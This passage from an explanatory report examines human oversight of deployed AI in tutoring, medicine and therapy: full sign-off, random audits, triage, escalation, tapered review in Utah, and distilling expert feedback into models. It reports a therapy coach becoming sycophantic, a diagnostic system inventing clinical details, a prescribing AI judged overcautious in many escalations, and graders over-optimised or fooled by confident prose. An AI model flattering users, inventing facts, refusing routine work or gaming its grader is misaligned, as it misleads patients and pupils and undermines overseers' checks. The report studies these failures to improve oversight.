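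In other respects it is a much better test. According to the trial's public registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each pupil stays in one group for the whole term, and the main outcome is a standardised mathematics test, on which tutoring has usually shown smaller effects. The registration planned for about 1,200 pupils and puts the chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two AI groups at 99.2%, but at only 58.6% for a difference of 0.1. Since the largest American tutoring programmes average an effect of 0.16, a real benefit from knowing the pupil could easily be too small for the trial to detect. The planned group with human tutors alone is smaller than either AI group, so the comparison of AI with people is even less sensitive. Tutors also move between groups from day to day, so they can again carry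 over what they learn from the AI. Eedi said in a newsletter during the trial that it expected results by September 2026.

Human tutors have a different role in a later trial of Eedi, which Goel (2026) registers in *Bridging the Gap*. The trial is planned for 28 schools and about 15,000 pupils during the 2026–27 school year. The AI opens a dialogue after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins when the pupil asks for help. Goel will compare classes that use the whole platform with classes taught as usual, so this trial will not isolate the effect of supervision either.

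### Sign-off after the conversation

A pupil in a tutoring chat needs each message before taking the next step, so the tutor has to be there. A medical consultation is easier to divide, because asking about symptoms takes a live conversation but the diagnosis can often wait an hour or two. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests a system built on this division, g-AMIE, which is a "guardrailed" version of Google's research system for medical conversations.

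The system works in three stages:

1. A language model interviews the patient by text. It takes a general history, then asks questions chosen to separate the likeliest diagnoses, and finally summarises what it has heard for the patient to confirm.
2. Before each reply reaches the patient, another component checks it for individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that person, and rewrites the reply if it finds any.
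3. After the conversation, the system writes a medical note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor reads these beside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss possible causes. The doctor approves all the advice, which is the part of the conversation that could do most harm. The rest, including the questions g-AMIE asks first, gets only an automatic check. That check uses a small amount of distilled judgement, since its instructions include 11 examples that medical students had labelled as advice or not.

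Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE with actors playing patients in 60 written scenarios. The actors went through each scenario three times: with g-AMIE, with an early-career primary care doctor, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. (Nurse practitioners and physician assistants are American clinicians who diagnose and treat patients, often under a doctor's supervision.) The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE, and wrote the same kind of note and message. More experienced doctors then reviewed every case without knowing who or what had conducted the interview, and a separate panel of doctors rated the results.

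| Share of scenarios | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview kept free of individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct condition listed first (graded by an AI) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewing doctor accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Panel rated the overall result favourably after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

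These figures do not show that g-AMIE is a better clinician than the people it was compared with. Doctors learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and usually tell the patient what they think as they go, and the doctors in the study had not been trained to withhold their views. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, say the set-up probably underestimates clinicians' abilities significantly. The patients were also played by actors. Google has since moved towards real care. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* mentions the first real-world clinical studies, and Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026) describe research towards an AI "co-clinician" that would work under a physician's authority.

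### Whether the doctors' edits helped

The study is better evidence about the effect of review than about how g-AMIE compares with the clinicians it was tested against, because the panel rated the notes both before and after the reviewing doctors edited them. The reviewers thought about 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically significant change. Yet the panel found that the reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. The same reviewers improved the early-career doctors' diagnoses in 12 scenarios, and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in ten.

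This resembles the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, where people improved on the results of an AI weaker than they were and worsened those of a stronger one. The doctors changed a great deal in the drafts, and sometimes changed the wrong things, so the problem does not seem to be automation bias, which would have led them to leave the drafts alone. Distrust of machines does not explain the changes either, because the doctors did not know which drafts came from an AI.

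Vedadi and colleagues suggest other explanations. Some of the effect could be regression to the mean, since a list that starts out very good has more room to get worse. The reviewing doctors had no training in this kind of oversight. They may also have edited the plan for a different setting from the one the panel had in mind, such as an emergency department rather than a local surgery. The edits also helped in ways that a rating of the diagnosis does not capture. Reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and their recommendations for follow-up appointments were better than the system's.

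Average quality may also be the wrong measure. Patients want a doctor to check an AI's advice mainly to catch the rare case in which it is dangerous. Sixty scenarios provide little evidence about such cases. If a system made no dangerous mistakes in 60 consultations, its true rate of dangerous mistakes could still be as high as about 5%. Most people would want a review that prevented one death in a thousand consultations, even if it made most notes slightly worse, but it would look like a failure in a study of this size.

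The seven reviewing doctors who were interviewed described editing as mentally demanding, partly because they felt that a single note had to suit the patient, other clinicians and whoever handled the billing. They complained that g-AMIE put the patient's account into one long paragraph when bullet points would have been quicker to read. They also disliked being able only to send the message or request another consultation, when they might have wanted to telephone the patient, order a blood test or send someone straight to hospital. Even so, the reviewing doctors rated overseeing g-AMIE as fair or better in 80% of cases, compared with 65% for overseeing the early-career doctors and 75% for overseeing the other clinicians.

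### Less waiting, but the same dependence on experts

Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than doctors in an earlier Google study spent on a full consultation by text. At that rate, a doctor could serve about two-thirds more patients (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67). The 40% figure is rough because it compares two separate studies. g-AMIE's cases also took slightly longer to review than the human clinicians' cases because its notes were longer. Still, the reduction is larger than the 14% in tutoring, probably because the doctor skips the live conversation.

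Delayed sign-off also lets a service keep its experts busier, because they can work through a list of cases. Suppose, in the simple queue from the previous section, that a review takes six minutes and the doctor is busy 95% of the time. Patients then wait two hours on average, which is acceptable for a mild rash but dangerous for chest pain. A tutor reviewing messages during a live lesson couldn't work at that load, because live review requires experts to be idle much of the time so that users don't have to wait.

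Some services fall between the two. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a medical chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, which assigns every conversation to a general practitioner who must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over. High-risk conversations are excluded from the start. Vedadi and colleagues object that such services depend on a clinician being available, and say their own approach removes this bottleneck. Under their approach, a doctor no longer has to be free when a patient writes, but still has to read every case, so ten times as many patients need ten times as many hours of reading.

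According to Naito's growth formula, a service whose caseload grows by 30% a year while its staff stays the same would reach capacity about two years later if each doctor could see two-thirds more patients. The 16% gain in tutoring would delay that point by about seven months. These gains are useful for a clinic or school with a waiting list. They hardly matter for a service with a billion users, because better drafting lets each expert serve more people, but under full review the total is still limited by the number of experts.

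### Where a professional has to sign

Medical services may be required to have an expert review their advice. Stutz and Harris state that diagnoses and treatment plans for individual patients are regulated activities, and that licensed professionals must review and approve them before the patient receives them. This is why g-AMIE withholds advice. Stutz and Harris write as researchers explaining a design, not as legal experts, and the rules vary considerably from place to place.

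Vedadi and colleagues state the requirement more loosely, saying that a licensed professional must remain responsible and accountable for decisions about care. A professional can be accountable for a decision without having approved it in advance. Some American states let nurse practitioners practise within a defined scope without routine involvement by a doctor. Others require a written agreement with a doctor, who may then audit their prescriptions or patient records, and still others require continuing supervision. A doctor who audits records afterwards supervises by checking a sample, but the nurse practitioner is a licensed professional, unlike an AI.

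Google and Eedi had tutors approve every message in the LearnLM trial because the companies thought the risks of AI carried more ethical weight with children, not because a law required it. Where the law demands a professional's approval for every case, a better AI can shorten the professional's work but cannot remove it. A tutoring company is freer to decide that its AI is good enough for tutors to read only some of the messages, but it then has to work out which ones.

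## When experts review only a sample

In sampled review, experts see only some of an AI's outputs. Engineers often call this keeping a human on the loop. A tutoring company whose tutors no longer approve every message has to choose which ones they read. It can pick finished conversations at random, which is an audit. It can use a second model to score every conversation and show tutors those with the worst scores, which is triage. Or it can use software to monitor each conversation as it happens and alert a tutor when something looks wrong, which is escalation. An audit measures how often the AI fails, and triage finds more of the failures in the same time, but only escalation lets a tutor help a pupil while the conversation is still going on.

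### What a random audit can show

Suppose clinicians read n conversations chosen at random and find nothing wrong. If the true share of bad conversations is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a sample of 3,000 contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be 0.1%. Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, offers an AI coach that has held 352,649 conversations. At a 0.1% failure rate, about 350 of those would be failures.

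The bound depends on the size of the sample and barely on the size of the service. Reading 3,000 conversations at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, whether the service has a thousand users or a billion, so an audit can keep up with growth, unlike full review. But at the same failure rate, more people are harmed as the service grows. At the 12 billion messages a week assumed earlier for ChatGPT, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 12 million bad messages.

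*Beyond Simulations* (2026) applies the rule to 20,000 real sessions with a mental-health AI. Clinicians who could not see the software's verdicts read 600 randomly chosen sessions, looking for mentions of suicide or self-harm and checking whether the AI had offered crisis resources. The study's upper bound on the rate of missed cases is 3/n, which for 600 sessions is 0.5%, or 100 of the 20,000.

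That bound is a share of all sessions, most of which presumably involved no such risk. If 2% of sessions mentioned self-harm, a random sample of 600 would contain only about 12 of them. A system that handled all 12 correctly could still mishandle as many as 22% of such sessions. To learn how an AI treats people in crisis, clinicians need to read many more of those conversations than a random sample supplies.

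The rule of 3/n also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad conversation they read. If they notice only half, the bound for a clean sample of 3,000 doubles to about 700 of Grow's conversations. The conversations must be independent too. Chatrath and colleagues warn that cases from the same patient or customer tend to resemble one another, so 3,000 conversations with 300 people provide less information than 3,000 with 3,000 people.

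The sample also has to be random, which is easy to get wrong. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of users' abuse of chatbots, describes a human audit of an automated judge in which the auditors took the first rows of each list. In one list, five of the seven genuine cases were in the first 22 rows, which was very unlikely to happen by chance, so the auditors' rate of agreement with the judge did not describe the whole list.

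Rare faults are hard to find by reviewing a sample. A fault in one conversation in 10,000 would have affected about 35 of Grow's conversations, but a random sample of 3,000 would have had only a 26% chance of including any of them. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, suggest that hospitals pool what they find across tasks that use the same ability of a model. In their hypothetical example, a model sometimes leaves information out of hospital summaries, visit notes and patients' discharge instructions. Each task has too few omissions to show a pattern, but pooling them shows that the model leaves things out when its input is too long.

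### What triage finds and misses

Suppose an automated evaluator flags 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and that 8% of the flagged ones and 2% of the others are poor. Clinicians would find about 80 poor conversations by reading 1,000 flagged ones, but only about 26 by reading 1,000 chosen at random. Reading flagged conversations is therefore the better use of their time if the aim is to find faults. But only 800 of the poor conversations are flagged, and clinicians who read only flagged conversations would miss the other 1,800.

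Triage alone also gives a misleading failure rate. The true rate in this example is 2.6%, but a company that looked only at flagged conversations would see 8%. If that figure later rose to 10%, the AI might have become worse, or the evaluator might have become better at flagging failures. The company can estimate the true rate by also reading a random sample of unflagged conversations and weighting each group's failure rate by its share of all conversations (0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.6%).

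A random sample of unflagged conversations is also the only dependable way to find problems the evaluator misses. The evaluator is usually another language model, and its scores may favor the same warm, confident prose that the chatbot tends to write. If so, it will give high marks to some of the replies that most need an expert's attention, and reading more of the flagged conversations will never reveal this. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* checked 29 conversations that its detectors had passed and found abuse in four of them (13.8%). With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5.5% to 30.6%.

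Comparing two detectors takes less expert time. In *Beyond Simulations*, a language model judged each session four times. Two psychologists then read any session that the model had flagged at least once but the service's own safety classifier had not. When the detectors disagree, at least one is wrong, so these sessions are worth expert review. This method still misses any fault that both detectors overlook.

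### Escalation and learning to defer

Escalation requires a rule for when to call an expert. Calling one whenever the software is unsure can send nearly every case to review. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) tested safety rules for mental-health chatbots, using software that sent a case to review whenever it could not establish a relevant fact. The software sent 431 of 500 borderline health questions (86%) to review, but only 42 of 294 conversations (14%) in a broader mix.

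A more careful approach is learning to defer, which means training a model to pass cases to an expert when the expert can take only a limited number. The model has to estimate how likely the AI is to be wrong and how likely the expert is to do better. Imagine a service that gets 100 questions a day and has an expert with time for 20:

| Kind of question | Number | AI is right | Expert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
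| Routine | 60 | 95% | 95% |
| Too vague to answer well | 20 | 50% | 55% |
| About combining medicines | 20 | 70% | 95% |

The AI alone answers 81 questions correctly on average. If it sends the expert the 20 questions it is least confident about, it sends the vague ones, and the total rises only to 82, about the same as for 20 chosen at random. If it sends the questions about medicines, where the expert adds most, the total rises to 86. An AI's uncertainty is therefore useful for choosing what the expert reviews only when the expert can resolve it.

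Training such a model requires cases that both the AI and the expert have answered, including some that are easy for the AI, so it uses up expert time that the method is meant to save. The expert's success rate may also change once the method is in use. Chatrath and colleagues, whose system sent people the cases in which the AI was least confident, point out that a stricter rule may send people harder cases, which they get right less often.

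Rules for choosing which cases an expert reviews are also harder to test in conversations. Chatrath and colleagues could test many rules on saved results because the AI finished each case before the rule decided whether a human should see it. But an expert who joins a tutoring chat changes what the pupil says next, so a developer has to test a rule there with real or simulated pupils.

### Grow Therapy's AI coach

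Grow Therapy uses random audit, triage and escalation together. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, describe how the company supervised its coach over about ten months. Their title uses "scalable oversight" for serving more people, not for judging work beyond the overseers' ability. Clients use the coach between sessions with a human therapist, to practise skills or think through a problem. The company supervises it in three layers:

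1. Before release, psychologists write the coach's instructions, which forbid it to diagnose, recommend medication or handle a crisis. They also design tests with simulated clients. One such client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals taking more medication than prescribed.
2. During each conversation, a separate language model checks every message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts or violence at home. If the danger seems serious, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.
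3. Afterwards, another model scores every conversation and clinicians read some of them. They give priority to safety events, read more of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and add a random sample of unflagged ones.

The clinicians found two faults that the company then fixed for everyone. The safety model had been sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the model's thresholds. The coach was also sycophantic, taking clients' side when they described conflicts with other people rather than helping them consider their own part. The company found that the coach's memory contributed to this, because with each turn the coach took in more of the client's version of events and increasingly echoed it. The company reduced how much of the earlier conversation the coach could see, and the coach's sycophancy scores improved.

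The sycophancy case is the best argument for sampled review in the study. Grow's tests with simulated clients include a score for sycophancy, but clinicians spotted the pattern in real conversations, perhaps because it took a long shared history to develop. A client who saw only her own conversations might have felt understood. OpenAI had also found that memory could make a model more sycophantic. The fix makes the coach remember less, so it also knows less about the person it is talking to.

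Scult and colleagues report that clinicians confirmed flagged conversations as poor at about four times the rate of unflagged ones. They say the flags capture "a substantial proportion" of quality concerns, but this depends on how many conversations the evaluator flags. If it flags a share f, and flagged conversations are four times as likely to be poor, then

share of poor conversations that are flagged = 4f ÷ (1 + 3f).

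If the evaluator flags one conversation in ten, it catches 31% of the poor ones. It has to flag one in five to catch half. Scult and colleagues don't report f, how many conversations clinicians read, what share of those were poor, or how many crises the safety model missed. They give mental health professionals the good advice to ask how often conversations receive human review, but they don't answer that question in their paper.

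Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, one advises it and one collaborates with it on research. These ties don't make their account false, and the faults they admit to are some of its most useful parts. But outsiders cannot check from the paper how well the supervision worked. The paper reports that clients' language became more positive or hopeful by the end of 61.9% of conversations, but this figure has no comparison group and comes from an automated score that a sycophantic coach might also do well on.

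### Whether clinicians could have read everything

Scult and colleagues argue that clinicians can't feasibly review every output at the scale that mental health care needs, but their own figures for Grow Therapy don't support this. The company has more than 25,000 clinicians in its network, so 352,649 conversations over ten months come to about 14 per clinician. At ten minutes each, reading them would take less than two and a half hours. More than half the clinicians have at least one client who uses the coach, and if only half the network did all the reading, each would have 28 conversations, or under five hours. If the whole network shared the reading, a hundred times as many conversations would take each clinician about five hours a week.

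They also cite research on vigilance, which finds that even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. This is a good reason not to give a small team hundreds of transcripts a week. It applies less to a therapist who reads one conversation every three weeks or so, especially when it concerns a client she will soon see again. Grow already lets therapists see their own clients' conversations.

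The harder problem is that the therapist must be available at the right moment. Full review has to happen before the coach's replies take effect, so reading Tuesday night's transcript on Friday is too late. To approve each reply beforehand, a therapist would have to be free whenever a client wrote, including at midnight and during other clients' sessions. But a coach between sessions is useful mainly because it is available when the therapist is not. Even Grow's escalation has this limit. It pauses the conversation at once, but the therapist may not see the alert for hours, so the human help available immediately is the crisis line.

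Someone also has to pay for the reading, which would take nearly 59,000 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that comes to about $5.9 million, or $17 a conversation. Payment systems may not cover this work. Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, has a fee schedule that pays for clinicians' work by the encounter, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). A therapist paid only for seeing clients has little reason to review even a few transcripts unpaid.

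### Tapered review in Utah

In tapered review, an expert checks everything at first, then checks less as evidence builds up. The best-documented example is in Utah, where the state's Office of AI Policy can agree to suspend certain rules for a company while it tests an AI. Under the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic uses an AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The office describes a similar arrangement with Legion Health for psychiatric medicines. A third company, Nolla Health, has an AI that can issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels, on terms reported in HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

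| Company | Doctor approves before sending | Doctor checks all afterwards | Monthly checks after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (original terms) | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | A random sample |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% of prescriptions |

To move to the next stage, an AI must complete the required number of cases and agree with the doctors often enough. Legion's AI must agree on more than 98% of cases in the first stage and more than 99% in the second. Nolla's must agree on at least 95% and miss no "hard stops", conditions such as pregnancy that require it to hand the case to a doctor. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a severe adverse event sends an AI like Nolla's back to full review. Nolla's first stage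 is stricter than ordinary care because two doctors must approve every prescription.

Samples this small reveal little about rare harms. By the rule of 3/n, if doctors find no dangerous renewal in 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. A clean record in Nolla's first 100 patients allows a rate of up to 3%. Doctronic's original rule was weaker still because its list had 191 drugs. With one prescription each, 250 patients would have provided about 1.3 checks per drug. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group can move to the next stage.

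Doctronic's early results also show that agreement is difficult to use as a test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and that the company's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor asked for more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought renewal appropriate. This step could only raise the score, because the second doctor saw only cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. A fair test would also include second opinions on some of the renewals that the first doctor approved.

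The 91% would fall short of Legion's and Nolla's targets. But the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical licensing board, says doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, a 98% target might require more agreement than two competent doctors usually reach. It would also reward an AI for copying the reviewers' habits, including bad ones. The severity of the disagreements matters at least as much as their number. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says none was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk" in the pilot's first few months.

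Pressure to reduce the experts' workload can affect what the AI passes to them. Doctronic's doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it escalated for clinical reasons. Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. Approving more may well be right for patients who need their medicine, but once doctors check only a sample, most of the errors the system lets through will reach patients without a doctor seeing them. Utah says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less.

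Doctronic has been slow to reach that point. In April 2026 the medical licensing board called for the state to suspend the programme, and the state refused. In October, when the pilot's first year was due to end, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Origo, reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal the AI recommended. The delay suggests that the state is applying its conditions seriously. It also means that the best-known case of tapered review produced no evidence in its first year about how safely the AI works with less review.

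Even after the taper is complete, when doctors check 10% of prescriptions each month, a fault that causes one bad prescription a month would take ten months, on average, to turn up in the sample. The doctors' work would also still grow in step with the number of patients. On the assumptions used earlier, OpenAI would need about 670,000 experts to check 10% of ChatGPT's messages. A random sample of fixed size would avoid that growth, but its results would apply only to the version of the AI that the experts had checked. A developer can change a model's behaviour for hundreds of millions of people within days, as the GPT-4o update showed.

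## How expert feedback is distilled into a model

An audit measures how often an AI fails, but someone still has to change the AI. When Grow Therapy's clinicians noticed that their AI coach was sycophantic, the company fixed it by hand. A developer who distills feedback instead uses the experts' judgements to change the model.

Distillation aims to produce a model that replies or grades as the expert would in conversations the expert never saw. It is therefore tested on whether it agrees with the expert on new cases. A model that had only memorised the expert's corrections would fail this test.

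When engineers distil a larger model's outputs into a smaller one, the larger model can label another million examples overnight. Experts have limited time, so researchers who study distilled feedback try to find out how few expert judgements are enough.

*ATLAS* (2026) describes a wildlife-monitoring system that both trains on expert feedback and stores experts' notes for later retrieval. Before deployment, its developers train a model on experts' judgements of video clips, including which frames the experts found decisive. The system also keeps experts' comments in a memory, as notes on an event or as rules of thumb for a site or season. A stored note is easy to correct and takes effect immediately, but it helps only if the system retrieves it when it is relevant. Training is slower and harder to undo, but it can improve replies in cases that nobody wrote a note about.

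An expert's correction can change a model by four main routes. The message about snow, in which the LearnLM tutor corrected 0.3 to one half and asked what the two chances need to add up to, can follow any of them.

### Edits as examples to imitate

The simplest route is to use the tutor's message as a demonstration. For each example, training makes the message more probable by reducing the quantity

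loss = −ln P(tutor's message | conversation).

Imitation keeps the whole message, including things the tutor might struggle to explain, such as its tone and where it stops. But the training examples don't show that the draft was wrong, or why. The model also has to learn from many examples which features of the message to repeat with other pupils.

Training on small edits may also teach a model to copy drafts instead of improving them. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had people revise 14,461 AI responses in line with other people's written comments, then trained a model to make such revisions. The model often returned the draft unchanged. The researchers suspect it learned to do this because human editors leave most words alone, so copying gets most words right. The tutors' median edit was only 59 characters, so a model trained to revise LearnLM's drafts could easily learn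 to copy too.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) treats an edit as a demonstration, a comparison and a cost. The edited text demonstrates what to write, the editor evidently preferred it to the draft, and the number of changes measures how much work the draft caused. That number is a crude measure of how much an edit matters for teaching, since changing 0.3 to 0.5 takes one character, about the same as deleting an emoji. The 2,691 drafts that LearnLM's tutors approved unchanged are demonstrations with a cost of zero, but they provide no comparisons.

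Misra and colleagues tested the first two readings on summaries and emails. Their editors were language models with hidden preferences about style. A thorough editor fixed everything it disliked, while a partial editor fixed only some of it. After training, a thorough editor revised each model's new drafts, and the researchers measured the changes relative to the draft's length, so lower is better:

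| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited text to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Training a model to imitate edited summaries worked well when the editor was thorough and hardly at all when the editor corrected only part of the text, since a model that imitates half-corrected text learns to write it. Training on comparisons between the draft and the edited version requires only that the edit be an improvement. But in one case, training on comparisons alone made the summaries worse, and the researchers noticed that models trained on comparisons tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The tutors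 in the LearnLM trial had to revise each draft until they were happy to send it, so their edits were probably more thorough than those of a busy user who fixes only one sentence.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry loss

On the second route, the tutor's message is the winner of a comparison and LearnLM's draft is the loser. The formula that turns a reward model's two scores into the probability of a preference is called the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, calls simple and widely used. Its loss for one comparison is

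loss = −ln P(winner over loser) = ln(1 + e^−(r_winner − r_loser)).

Suppose the reward model at first gives the draft 0.5 and the tutor's message 0.2. Its estimated probability that the tutor prefers the tutor's message is then 43%, and the loss is 0.85. Training raises the score of the tutor's message and lowers the draft's in proportion to the probability of the wrong choice, here 57%, so the model learns most from comparisons it gets wrong. Once the tutor's message scores 1.2 and the draft −0.8, the probability of the right choice is 88% and the loss is 0.13. The adjustments are now much smaller because the probability of the wrong choice has fallen to 12%.

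Adding ten points to both scores would leave the loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the difference between them. A reward model trained this way can rank two replies to a pupil, but a high score does not mean that a reply is good enough to send, because the top-ranked draft can still be poor if all the drafts are.

The reward model also has to infer the tutor's reason, which could be the correct figure, the new question or the word "ADD" in capitals. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models need many comparisons and tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. In the usual method, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and used to train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, people compare answers that models wrote. In an edited pair, however, a person has written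 part of the preferred answer, so the reward model may also learn to reward signs of human writing instead of good teaching.

### Rubrics and written principles

The third route starts from the tutor's reasons. Someone turns the correction into a rubric, and an AI grader checks each new reply against it. The reward is the number of points earned divided by the number available. A rubric for the snow question might look like this:

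| Criterion | Points | LearnLM's draft | Tutor's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads option C as one half | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Asks a question that leads to the rule about adding up to one | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Avoids stating the rule outright | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The points follow Gunjal and colleagues' weights for essential criteria, important criteria and pitfalls. To train a model, they had it write 16 answers to each question, scored the answers with GPT-4o-mini, and made answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A rubric records the reason for a correction, so another teacher can read and challenge it. But it leaves out anything the expert didn't write down. This rubric would also be of little use for a question about fractions.

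A developer can write more general principles, such as "do not give away the answer", and apply them to every conversation. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, used a fixed list of principles in this way. General principles need less expert time, but they leave more to the AI grader's judgment. When Gunjal and colleagues used one generic rubric for every question, the model did worse than when each question had its own rubric.

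They also compared several uses of expert knowledge on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 20.4% when trained to imitate expert answers and 34.8% when trained on the doctors' rubrics. Training on rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers worked about as well, at 35.9%, but the score fell to 32.0% when the rubrics were written without those answers. Expert input therefore helped, but experts did not have to write the rubrics themselves.

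The comparison between imitation and rubrics is not quite fair, because HealthBench is itself a rubric test. GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers in both training and the final test, so a model that had learned which answers GPT-4o-mini grades highly would do well on both.

### Written critiques

On the fourth route, the tutor writes a critique: "Option C is one half, not 0.3. The pupil has forgotten that the two chances must add up to one, so ask about that." A developer can train a grader to write critiques like this before giving a mark, or train the main model to revise its drafts in response to them. A critique identifies and explains the fault, which a comparison does not. It also deals with one particular reply, so it can mention a mistake that nobody thought to include in a rubric.

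Wang, Zeng and colleagues built a system in which one model writes a draft, a second comments on it and a third revises it. They trained the second and third on the work of more than 7,000 people, who wrote comments of 50 to 250 words without AI help. In March 2025 the system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult requests, against 90.4 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Part of this result came from using more computing power on each answer, since the system could write many drafts and comments and choose among the revisions.

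Critiques take longer to write than comparisons, and critiques from several people are harder to combine. Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected three to five comments on each response and kept the three whose ratings agreed most, because they had found that outliers tended to be wrong. If even those three disagreed too much, they dropped the response. This is sensible for general questions and a varied workforce. But if only one doctor in five notices a dangerous drug interaction, this rule could discard the most valuable comment.

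### Ye and Benton's experiments

The most direct test of how far a limited stock of critiques can go is by Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They study work that an expert can judge well but that an AI produces too fast for the expert to keep up. They call this scalable oversight, but it is distillation in the sense used here. Their method is a loop:

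1. The model writes answers, and the expert comments on a limited number of them and gives each a score out of 100.
2. The researchers use this feedback to improve a weaker grader, which is based on the same model they are training.
3. The model trains against the weaker grader, with no expert involved.
4. The researchers stop, collect fresh expert feedback on the model's new answers, update the grader and continue.

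The researchers ran the loop in two settings. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and the expert was Claude Opus 4.1. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI safety research and planned the best first experiment for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. To find the best achievable result, they also trained each model directly on up to about 100,000 of the expert's scores. This raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans.

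They report the performance gap recovered, meaning the share of that improvement that a cheaper method achieves. The savings are in expert grades, compared with direct training:

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader without expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Expert feedback put into the grader's prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer grades | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer grades |
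| Grader fine-tuned on expert feedback, smaller amounts | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer grades | 100%, with 10 times fewer grades |
| Grader fine-tuned on expert feedback, larger amounts | 100%, with 3 times fewer grades | 100% |

Putting feedback into the prompt, either as a rubric or as examples of graded work, helped with stories. It did not help with research plans, where the result was 35%, slightly worse than the 39% Haiku achieved without expert feedback. Rewriting the rubric a second or third time added little. Most of the expert grades were used to choose between prompts and to check whether training had gone too far, so the prompts contained very little expert work.

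Fine-tuning the grader worked much better, but it needed a large first batch of expert feedback. After fine-tuning on only a few examples, Qwen3-8B agreed with the expert less than it had before, and the researchers recommend starting with thousands. They then added new feedback every few hundred training steps.

The expert's written comments were crucial. With a grader trained on scores alone, over-optimisation occurred within 200 steps in every round, even though that grader had as much data as the most heavily trained story grader. A grader given only the comments did as well as one given both comments and scores. This is convenient for human experts, who can usually explain what is wrong with a reply more easily than they can decide whether it deserves 71 or 74. Ye and Benton tested the score-only grader with stories but not with research plans.

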